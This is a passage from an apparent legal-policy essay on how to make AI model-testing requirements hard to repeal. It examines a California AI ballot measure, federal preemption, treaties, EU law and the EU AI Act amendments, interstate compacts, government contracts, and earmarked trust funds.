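In February 2026 Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), from eight child safety and technology groups, sent legislators a letter objecting to the measure. Its main duties concerned "severe harm", defined as physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which excluded emotional damage to a child. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, and the measure appeared to rule out class actions over harm to children from AI. These limits on companies' liability would have been as hard to change as the duties. The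 letter described the amendment rule as handcuffs that gave developers certainty at the public's expense.

Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in both houses at the time, so they could have reached two thirds without Republican votes. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes might have been the larger obstacle. The sponsors' findings listed supporting "economic progress" alongside protecting children. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* reports critics' worry that this phrase would limit later legislators. A company could have argued in court that an expensive new safety rule did not further economic progress, and under *Amwest* a large legislative majority would not have defeated that argument. Proposition 24 avoids the problem because its purposes mostly favor more privacy.

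The sponsors mainly answered that the rules were not weak. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Common Sense Media said that no other American law on young people's use of AI would be as strong, whichever way the measure passed, but did not respond directly to the letter's criticisms. Its founder, Jim Steyer, had said he would use whatever route worked. He had some reason to, since the governor had vetoed his group's bill after the legislature passed it, and a governor cannot veto an initiative. The veto explains going to the ballot, but not the two-thirds clause, which his group's own measure had not included.

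The measure also set aside no money for the state to carry it out, a gap that neither side dwelt on. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the measure to cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for the attorney general's department to write rules and review audits. Even a legislature that could not change the law could have refused to pay for enforcing it.

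By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure, according to a statement from Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and the AI policy group Encode AI. OpenAI did not withdraw the measure then, and in March a coalition of more than two dozen groups asked it to. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Decrypt that OpenAI had $10 million in its campaign committee and was using the measure as a threat while legislators negotiated. The campaign does not seem to have resumed before the June deadline for signatures.

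Legislators then passed a chatbot law of their own, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and exposes companies to liability if they fail to act on signs of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Because it is an ordinary statute, a simple majority can strengthen or weaken it.

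The bargain resembles the one Mactaggart struck in 2018. Billen saw the threat of an initiative as a way for companies to steer legislators, but Mactaggart had used it against companies. That threat may be the most useful part of the initiative process for supporters of AI testing, although a law won through the threat has none of an initiative's protection. Mactaggart got that protection by going back to the ballot two years later.

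### Preemption

Congress can override all of these state laws with an ordinary federal statute, which would face only the usual hurdles, including the Senate's 60-vote rule. Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law prevails over state constitutions as well as state statutes, so Congress could override an AI testing requirement even if Californians had put it in their constitution by a large majority.

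In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not forbid state legislatures to pass laws. Congress can still regulate companies directly and exempt them from state rules on the same subject, so a well-drafted bill avoids this limit.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. Large developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. A document from Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New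 York and Illinois among those the bill would make federal, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the states' minimum standards into a maximum.

The draft would override a state law that required companies to submit models for testing while building them, because it would regulate development. A law that required testing only when a company offered a model to Californians would have a better chance of surviving, but it would miss models that companies use only internally, like the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

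A preempted state law stays on the books and generally applies again once the federal statute lapses. If Congress let the three-year preemption expire, a voter-passed testing law would come back into force without another vote, but a law that state legislators had repealed in the meantime would not.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would bring the United States close to a federal version of the example AI law, but it would displace the state versions. By late that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a mild one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

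As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change. President Trump could still veto a federal standard. His December 2025 order targeted state AI laws, so preemption is the obvious concession for him to seek in return for signing one.

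If Congress agreed to that exchange, a California testing body set up like the privacy agency would keep its board, staff and guaranteed budget, but the companies it was meant to test could ignore it.

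## Treaties, European Union law and interstate compacts

No legislature ranks above Congress or the British Parliament, but a national government can promise other governments that it will keep testing AI models. For example, Britain and the United States could sign a treaty in 2028 in which each promises to run a public testing body for thirty years.

The treaty creates an obligation between the two countries. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement whose rules most governments accept, a country cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. But in each country's courts, the treaty has only the force that the country's constitution gives it. If Congress ended testing in 2035, the United States would be in breach, and Britain could protest, retaliate or close its own testing body, but an American developer could still release an untested model without breaking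 any law.

### American treaties and later statutes

The U.S. Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, alongside federal statutes. In three cases from the 1880s, the Supreme Court held that a treaty is no harder to undo than a statute, even though the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to make one.

In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipowners challenged a federal tax of fifty cents for each immigrant they landed, and some argued that it violated treaties with their passengers' home countries. The Supreme Court held that, as far as American courts are concerned, Congress can modify or repeal a treaty just as it can any other law. Enforcement otherwise depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that made the treaty. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), merchants who imported sugar from the Dominican Republic claimed that a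 treaty entitled them to the duty-free treatment that Hawaiian sugar enjoyed. The Court reasoned that treaties and statutes have equal rank, so the later one prevails under the last-in-time rule. Congress had passed the sugar duty after the treaty, so the duty applied.

Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for twelve years when he went home for a visit in 1887. He carried a certificate entitling him to return, and a treaty of 1880 protected the right of labourers like him to come and go. Congress cancelled all such certificates a week before his ship got back. In 1889 the Supreme Court accepted that the new law broke the treaty but upheld the law, so officials could turn him away.

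Judges soften the rule a little. In *Cook v. United States* (1933) the Court refused to read a tariff law as overriding a treaty with Britain on searching ships, because Congress had not clearly expressed that purpose. This judicial habit would give an AI treaty roughly the protection of a clause requiring clear words to override it, even without such a clause.

American courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes a statute to implement them. Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder in 1993 and did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held, six to three, that neither the ruling nor the president's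 instruction bound Texas. The United States had promised in the United Nations Charter that it "undertakes to comply" with such rulings, and the majority read those words as a commitment to act later through the political branches. Congress had not acted, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Courts would probably interpret the word the same way in a treaty in which each country "undertakes" to test AI models.

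A treaty also cannot fund the testing, because Congress must still appropriate the money. Members of the United Nations have a treaty duty to pay their share of its budget, yet Congress withheld payments for years, and by the late 1990s the United States owed more than $1 billion by the UN's count.

### Presidents who leave

The US Constitution has no procedure for leaving a treaty. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that the Senate or Congress had to agree. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Powell thought it was too early to decide, because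 Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president.

Later presidents have relied on that outcome. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2020 the Trump administration withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members conduct unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory, even though a statute required 120 days' notice to Congress first. The administration's lawyers considered the statute unconstitutional. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

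In December 2023, Congress passed a statute forbidding the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. Supporters of an AI treaty could seek a similar statute. A later Congress could repeal it, but a president who withdrew in violation of it would create the kind of open conflict with Congress that Powell wanted to see before a court stepped in.

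Leaving a treaty does not repeal a statute. If Congress passed the example AI law to carry out the 2028 treaty, and a president then withdrew from the treaty, the duty to test would continue until Congress ended it. The drafters could accidentally lose this protection, for instance by writing that the duty applies "to models covered by the treaty". A treaty is most useful when it supplements a statute that would work without it.

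### Why a treaty changes nothing in Britain by itself

British courts go further than American ones and recognize no rights or duties under a treaty unless Parliament has enacted it. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up by treaty to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued Britain and the other member countries. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled against the creditors, partly because their claims rested on a treaty that Parliament had never enacted.

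The rule prevents ministers, who make treaties in the monarch's name, from using them to change the law without Parliament. Since 2010 a statute has required ministers to show most treaties to Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The Commons can keep postponing ratification, but this procedure creates no duty for any company. An AI developer in London would have no duties under the 2028 treaty until Parliament passed an Act. Parliament could repeal that Act as easily as any other.

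### Factortame

European law bound the British Parliament while Britain belonged to the European Communities and then the European Union (EU). The European Communities Act 1972 made European law enforceable in British courts and required judges to apply any Act "passed or to be passed" subject to European law. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had held since 1964 that European law prevails over national law, including laws passed later.

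In 1988 Parliament passed the Merchant Shipping Act to stop Spanish-owned companies from registering boats in Britain and catching fish from the British quota. Owners and managers now had to be British. Factortame, one of the companies, argued that this discriminated against other Europeans. In 1989 the House of Lords thought it had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament while the case went on, and asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling. The European court replied that a national judge must set aside a national rule if that rule is all that prevents the judge from temporarily protecting European rights. In 1990 the House of Lords ordered the minister not to enforce the nationality conditions against the companies. The British government later paid them tens of millions of pounds in damages.

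Under the last-in-time rule, the Act of 1988 should have prevailed over the Act of 1972. It did not, so *Factortame* is a case of one British parliament limiting a later one. Lord Bridge explained that Parliament had accepted the limitation voluntarily in 1972, when it knew what European law required. Wade thought only a revolution could change which Acts judges obey, and he concluded that a revolution had taken place.

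However, Lord Denning had said in a 1979 equal-pay case that if Parliament deliberately and expressly repudiated the European treaty, judges would have to follow the new Act. No British government tested this by defying a single rule while staying a member. Other governments would have objected, and the European Commission, which proposes and enforces Union law, could have sued. Such defiance can be expensive. In 2021 the Union's court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges.

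A government that disliked one European rule therefore had to persuade the other members to change it, or leave the Union and lose everything else that came with membership. This protected each rule far better than a two-thirds clause would have. It also gave opponents of different rules a reason to join forces. British fishermen, for example, campaigned hard to leave.

### Leaving under Article 50

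Under Article 53, the Treaty on European Union is "concluded for an unlimited period", but Article 50 lets any member state leave under its own constitutional rules, with two years to negotiate terms unless all the member states agree to extend. In June 2016 British voters chose to leave by 52 percent to 48. Ministers planned to give notice without an Act of Parliament, but in *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court held, eight to three, that they needed one, because leaving would remove a source of domestic law that Parliament had created. Parliament passed the Act within weeks, and the final Commons stage was carried by 494 votes to 122. Britain left on 31 January 2020.

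British ministers can normally leave a treaty without asking Parliament. Under *Miller*, however, they might need Parliament's approval to leave an AI treaty if a British AI Act had made the treaty's rules directly enforceable in domestic law, as Parliament had done with European law.

The limit that European law placed on Parliament lasted 47 years, outlived several changes of government, and ended three and a half years after a national vote to leave the Union. Parliament copied most European law into domestic law so that it would not vanish overnight. A government bill of 2022 would have let much of that law lapse automatically at the end of 2023, but ministers abandoned the plan and listed about 600 laws for repeal instead. A European testing rule would probably have survived after 2020, but as an ordinary law that a simple majority could repeal.

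The supremacy of EU law in the United Kingdom was not permanent, because Parliament could always end it by ordinary majorities. The judges in *Factortame* were obeying the European Communities Act 1972, and they stopped when Parliament repealed it. The case does not show that a two-thirds clause in a domestic AI Act would work, because such a clause would have no foreign court to enforce it and no other governments with a stake in its survival.

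### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any other law in force to the example AI law. As a regulation, it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation and overrides conflicting national statutes, and no national parliament can repeal it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

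The Union's own legislature can change the Act by the procedure that passed it. The Commission proposes a change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must approve it. Approval in the Council usually takes 15 of the 27 states, together holding 65 percent of the population. Opponents need four states with more than 35 percent of the population to block a change.

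On 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force, the Commission proposed to amend it as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of bills to simplify the Union's technology laws. Legislators split off the AI part and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the main rules on high-risk systems, which were due to do so on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm White & Case, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The table gives the main dates.

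| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
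| Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment also permanently narrowed some duties. It took machinery off the list of products that must meet the full high-risk rules directly, tightened the definition of a "safety component", and reduced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their learning. But White & Case note that it also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the duties on those models were neither suspended nor postponed.

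In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their supervisory bodies. They add that the changes do not reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for the sixteen months in which a hiring system that the original Act would have covered escapes the high-risk rules. The example AI law could face the same problem. If companies cannot comply until someone writes a standard or appoints an inspector, anyone who delays that work creates an argument for postponing the duty.

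The Commission tests general-purpose models, so national governments have little control over that testing. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, and a government can leave its own authority short of staff. The Commission has more control. It set up the AI Office by its own decision and can reorganise it, and it can move the Act's computing threshold for the riskiest models, 10²⁵ operations, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Office is funded from the Union's budget, whose overall ceilings the member states fix unanimously for several years at a time. That makes a sudden cut less likely than in Washington, but it does not guarantee the AI Office enough staff. By October 2026, the Commission was facing complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

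A French government elected on a promise to scrap AI testing could do very little alone, but fifteen governments that agreed, with the support of the Commission and a majority in the Parliament, could scrap it within a year. The omnibus took just over eight months.

### Treaties on AI

The first international treaty on AI is much weaker than Union law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including three of the organisation's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, among them Britain and the United States. The convention had not taken effect by then because only the EU had ratified it, on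 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

On paper, the Council of Europe's AI convention addresses two ways to undo an AI law without repealing it. Article 26 requires each country to have an oversight mechanism that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs, so a government that packed its testing body with allies or denied it resources could be in breach. But the duty to require testing before release applies only "where appropriate", which gives governments wide discretion to decide that testing is not appropriate. The convention also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

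Countries must settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court can order a government to comply. Article 35 lets any country leave at any time, without giving a reason, by writing to the Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a government that gave notice on 10 January would leave on 1 May.

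Britain now wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The announcement leaves open whether the compact would be a treaty. The G20 has no founding treaty or court, and its declarations are political statements, so a compact in the usual G20 form would not be legally binding. Even a political text needs the agreement of the United States, which, Uuk writes, opposes international regulation on the ground that it would slow innovation.

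Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill. Legislating first would be better for durability, because a British Act would bind ministers and companies from the day it took effect, whatever other countries did. An agreement signed first would not bind British companies and might become a reason to delay the bill.

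A weak international agreement can still make repeal harder. If a dozen countries accepted one another's test results, a developer whose home government closed its testing body would have to get its testing done abroad, and might lobby to keep the domestic body. That protection would depend on firms finding it more convenient to test at home, and no government has yet agreed to such a scheme in the Manchester Compact.

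### Compacts between American states

The U.S. Constitution lets states enter compacts with one another if Congress consents. A compact with this consent is a federal statute as well as a contract. It therefore overrides contrary state law, including laws passed by later legislatures, which the Ohio statute in *Newton* could not override.

West Virginia joined a compact with other states to clean up the Ohio River, but around 1950 its auditor refused to pay the state's share. The state's highest court upheld his refusal, partly because the compact committed future legislatures to appropriate money. In *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a single state cannot make the final decision on whether its agreement with other states is valid.

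The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) shows the limits of such a compact. In 1953 the two states created a Waterfront Commission to fight organised crime in their shared port by licensing dock workers and investigating crime. Each governor appointed one of its two members. About 70 percent of the workers were then on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, its own side accounted for more than 80 percent of the cargo and hours worked. That year New Jersey passed a law to leave the compact, and New York objected.

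The compact required both states to agree to any amendment but had no provision on withdrawal. The Court unanimously allowed New Jersey to withdraw, applying the ordinary contract rule that either party may end a contract that calls for continuing performance for an indefinite time. It added that a state does not easily give up its power to protect people and property, and that neither state had intended the commission to be permanent. The rule does not cover compacts that fix boundaries or divide water. New York also cited the law of treaties, but the Court found it unclear whether a country may leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

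States can avoid this problem by specifying in a compact whether and how a member may withdraw. The Court noted that states may prohibit unilateral withdrawal and that some have. The Snake River Compact, between Idaho and Wyoming, continues until both legislatures end it with Congress's consent. The Delaware River Basin Compact allows a state to leave on its own only after 100 years. Both concern rivers, so they are imperfect models for a regulatory body, and the Court's remark about prohibiting withdrawal was not needed to decide the case. Still, a clear clause would fill the gap that allowed New Jersey to win.

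California and New York, which both have frontier AI safety laws, could set up a joint testing body under a compact that neither may leave for 25 years. They would need an Act of Congress, because without congressional consent a compact binds states only as far as state law does. After California changed its tax rules in 2012, taxpayers argued that a multistate tax compact, which Congress had never approved, still entitled them to the old formula. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in *Gillette v. Franchise Tax Board* (2015), holding that the legislature was free to depart from the compact.

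A Congress willing to approve the AI compact might well be willing to pass a federal testing law, which would cover every state. If Congress did approve the compact, a hostile California legislature could not end the testing by itself. A later federal law overriding "state laws" on AI might not override the compact, since it would be federal law too. Congress could still repeal the compact explicitly, a power the Waterfront Compact expressly reserved to Congress.

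The agency's weak point would be control. If it had one member from each state, a single hostile governor could block its decisions by appointing someone who agreed to nothing. A larger board with staggered terms would help, but each state would have to share power with people its voters did not choose. Funding would be less of a problem than in most of the other designs, because a compact can give its agency an income that neither legislature votes on each year. The Waterfront Commission, for example, was funded mainly by a levy on port employers' payrolls.

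## Government contracts, trust funds and earmarked fees

An interstate compact can bind later legislatures partly because it is a contract, and contracts are the main exception American courts recognise to the rule against binding a successor. In *Newton*, Justice Swayne allowed for the exception when the bargain concerned private rights or property. A government that wanted AI testing to last could therefore try promising it to someone by contract. It could also try to protect the testing body's funding by earmarking a particular tax or fee for it.

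### A promise to savings banks

The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, became insolvent. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over. If a failing thrift owed its depositors $1 billion and held loans worth $900 million, regulators let the buyer record the missing $100 million as an asset, called goodwill. The buyer could count the goodwill towards the capital that every thrift had to hold and write it off over decades.

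In August 1989 Congress sharply limited the use of goodwill as capital, which put many thrifts that had complied with the old rules in violation. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts whose owners brought the case. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and was liable as any other party would be.

The 1989 statute stayed in force and the thrifts had to comply with it, but the government paid them damages. One of the three, Glendale Federal, eventually received about $381 million. Posner and Vermeule describe *Winstar* as an application of the Constitution's ban on impairing the obligation of contracts, but that clause restricts only the states. People who contract with the federal government rely mainly on ordinary contract law, which usually gives them compensation and leaves the new statute in force.

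Judges are also reluctant to read a government contract as a promise not to legislate. California and other states had brought their employees into Social Security under agreements that let a state withdraw on two years' notice. Congress abolished the right to withdraw in 1983, and in 1986 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change. The Court said a government keeps its power to change the law unless the contract surrenders that power in unmistakable terms.

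The justices in *Winstar* disagreed about how this rule applied. Justice Souter thought it was irrelevant because the thrifts wanted payment rather than an exemption from the new statute. Justice Scalia thought the rule applied and the promises were clear enough to satisfy it. The Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* notes that Justice Breyer seemed to doubt whether the rule should ever displace normal contract interpretation. None of these views had five votes, so drafters of federal contracts cannot be sure how explicit a promise about future regulation has to be.

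### Bonds and lotteries

State contracts can get stronger protection, because a court may strike down a law that breaks them. In 1962 New York and New Jersey wanted the Port Authority, which ran their shared bridges, tunnels and airports, to take over a bankrupt commuter railway. Investors feared that the railway's losses would use up the tolls that backed the authority's bonds. The states therefore promised by statute to limit the authority's spending on passenger trains while the bonds were outstanding. In 1974, during the energy crisis, they repealed the promise so that tolls could pay for more public transport.

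A bank acting for the bondholders sued, and in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977) the Supreme Court struck down the repeal by four votes to three. The majority said a state may break its own contract only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. It gave the legislature less deference than usual, because a state that cancels its own obligations has an interest in the result. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the ruling let one legislature control its successors' transport policy.

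This is about as close as American law comes to an irrepealable statute, but the promise was financial and made to identifiable lenders. The majority accepted that a state cannot contract away its police power.

In 1867 Mississippi's legislature sold a company the right to run a lottery for twenty-five years, in return for $5,000 and a yearly payment. The state then adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries and sued to close the business. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court let the state close it without compensation, and Chief Justice Waite wrote that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals."

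A state that promised an AI company twenty-five years without safety rules could probably break that promise too, because requiring tests of dangerous products is a clear use of the police power. Under *Winstar*, a federal promise to pay the company if the rules change is more likely to be enforceable.

### Who can enforce the promise

Suppose that in 2027 the federal government leases land to an AI company for a data centre. In one clause, the government agrees to compensate the company if Congress later requires government tests and the tests cause delays. In another, the company agrees to let government staff test its models for twenty years.

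Congress passes the example AI law in 2029. The company has to submit its models, but it can claim damages under the compensation clause if the officials who signed the lease had authority to promise compensation. In 2033 a new administration that opposes testing offers to delete the lease's access clause. The company agrees, and access ends after six of the promised twenty years, without a vote in Congress.

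Contracts protect firms from new regulation more readily than they protect the public from deregulation, because whoever receives a promise can also waive it. A company will hold the government to a promise that saves the company money. The government receives companies' promises on the public's behalf, and a later government may not want to enforce them.

Members of the public can rarely enforce government contracts themselves. Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal health department limiting the prices they charged certain clinics. A California county that ran such clinics sued, alleging overcharging. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the county could not enforce agreements to which it was not a party, even though they existed for the clinics' benefit.

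The government could also hire private laboratories to do the testing under long contracts. But standard federal contracts let officials end them whenever that suits the government. The contractor recovers its costs and some profit on work already done, but not the profits it expected from the remaining years. A long contract would therefore make cancelling the testing slightly more expensive, but would not prevent it.

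Promises to pay companies are more durable. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 said that the government "shall pay" insurers part of their losses in the first three years of the new insurance markets. Congress later barred the health department from using its main funds for these payments, but it did not repeal the promise. In 2020 the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion.

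A drafter could partly correct the imbalance by giving the promise to an outsider who has no reason to release it. Landowners do this with conservation easements, which give a charity a permanent right to prevent building on the land, even after it is sold. Christopher Serkin's *Public Entrenchment Through Private Law* (2011) explores how local governments can bind their successors with such devices. In the data centre lease, the company could promise access to a group of states as well as to Washington, and agree that nobody could change the clause without the states' consent. The company would want something valuable in return, and Congress could still override the arrangement by statute.

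### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

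The Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), so it is not a binding contract like those in *Winstar*. A contract for the same purpose would give each company something in return, define the audits precisely enough for a judge to tell whether they had taken place, and set a payment for breach, such as $50 million for each model released without an audit.

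Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei seems closer, because the Accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations". A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a claim of deceiving consumers, but only if the Federal Trade Commission chose to bring one.

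Other AI companies' arrangements with Washington are more specific. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Even if a court would enforce such an agreement, a later administration could stop asking for the models.

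### What a trust fund protects

In private law, a trustee holds property for someone else and answers to a court for misusing it. A federal trust fund, however, is an account in the Treasury's books that the government owns. The law directs certain income into the account and limits what the government may spend the balance on. Congress can change the income, the purposes or the payments by passing another law.

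Eric Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), the main study of trust funds, treats them as a way for politicians to make long-term promises believable. Such a promise is strongest when the people who pay the earmarked tax expect to receive the benefit, because they will see a cut as theft. President Franklin Roosevelt financed Social Security through payroll taxes for that reason. He said the taxes gave workers a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, and that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme (quoted in Levinson and Sachs).

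The Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), by five votes to four, that workers who pay Social Security taxes have no accrued property right in future benefits. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid the taxes for nineteen years and retired on $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a statute passed two years earlier. The majority upheld the loss of his pension, reasoning that the programme has to adapt to changing conditions and that Congress had expressly reserved the power to amend or repeal any part of it.

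An AI testing fund would have less political protection than Social Security. AI companies would pay and the whole public would benefit, so the people who benefit could not say that they had paid in and wanted their money back. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Waste Fund.

Under a 1982 statute, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund. In return the government signed contracts to start taking their used fuel by the end of January 1998, but it never did. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Obama administration abandoned it, and Congress stopped paying for the work. The law reserved the money for waste disposal, but officials could not spend it without an appropriation, so the balance grew to about $30 billion as the fees kept coming in.

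In November 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the energy secretary to propose reducing the nuclear waste fee to zero. The government had no current plan for a repository, and its estimates of the final cost ranged so widely that they could justify almost any fee. Collection stopped in May 2014. The power companies had also sued for breach of contract, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages from general funds. It has still not built the repository that the trust fund was meant to pay for.

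Alaska's Permanent Fund has stronger protection because voters put it in the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals goes into the fund, and the principal can be used only for investments that earn income. The legislature controls the earnings, and since 1982 the state has used them to pay most residents a yearly dividend under a formula set by ordinary statute.

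In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, faced a large deficit and vetoed about half the money for the Permanent Fund dividend, which fell from roughly $2,000 a person to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto, because the constitution generally forbids earmarking state revenue and its exception for the fund does not cover the dividend. Politicians have set the amount each year since. The dividend ought to be among the hardest payments in America to cut because it goes to hundreds of thousands of voters, but it proved much less secure than the fund's principal.

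A state could create a similar endowment for AI testing. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, $2.5 billion would pay for a body costing $100 million a year. The constitutional text would have to protect the spending as well as the principal, because otherwise the testing might end even though the endowment remained.

Congress cannot get the same security by approving money in advance. It used to approve the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding two years ahead, partly to shield broadcasters from political pressure, but in July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved. The Senate voted 51 to 48 for the cancellation under a procedure that rules out a filibuster, and the corporation announced within weeks that it would close.

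### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress's most ambitious recent attempt to protect a regulator's funding was for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010 after the financial crisis to regulate products such as mortgages, credit cards and payday loans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains that the director decides each quarter how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must transfer that amount up to a cap. The cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labour costs, and had reached $785 million by 2024. The statute bars the House and Senate appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

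Payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that each house of Congress must periodically approve an agency's funding so that either can block it by doing nothing.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd.* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. The Constitution's two-year limit on appropriations applies only to the army, and the first Congress had let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves indefinitely from the money they collected. Congress could therefore give an AI testing body a permanent income, so its supporters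 would not have to win a funding vote every year.

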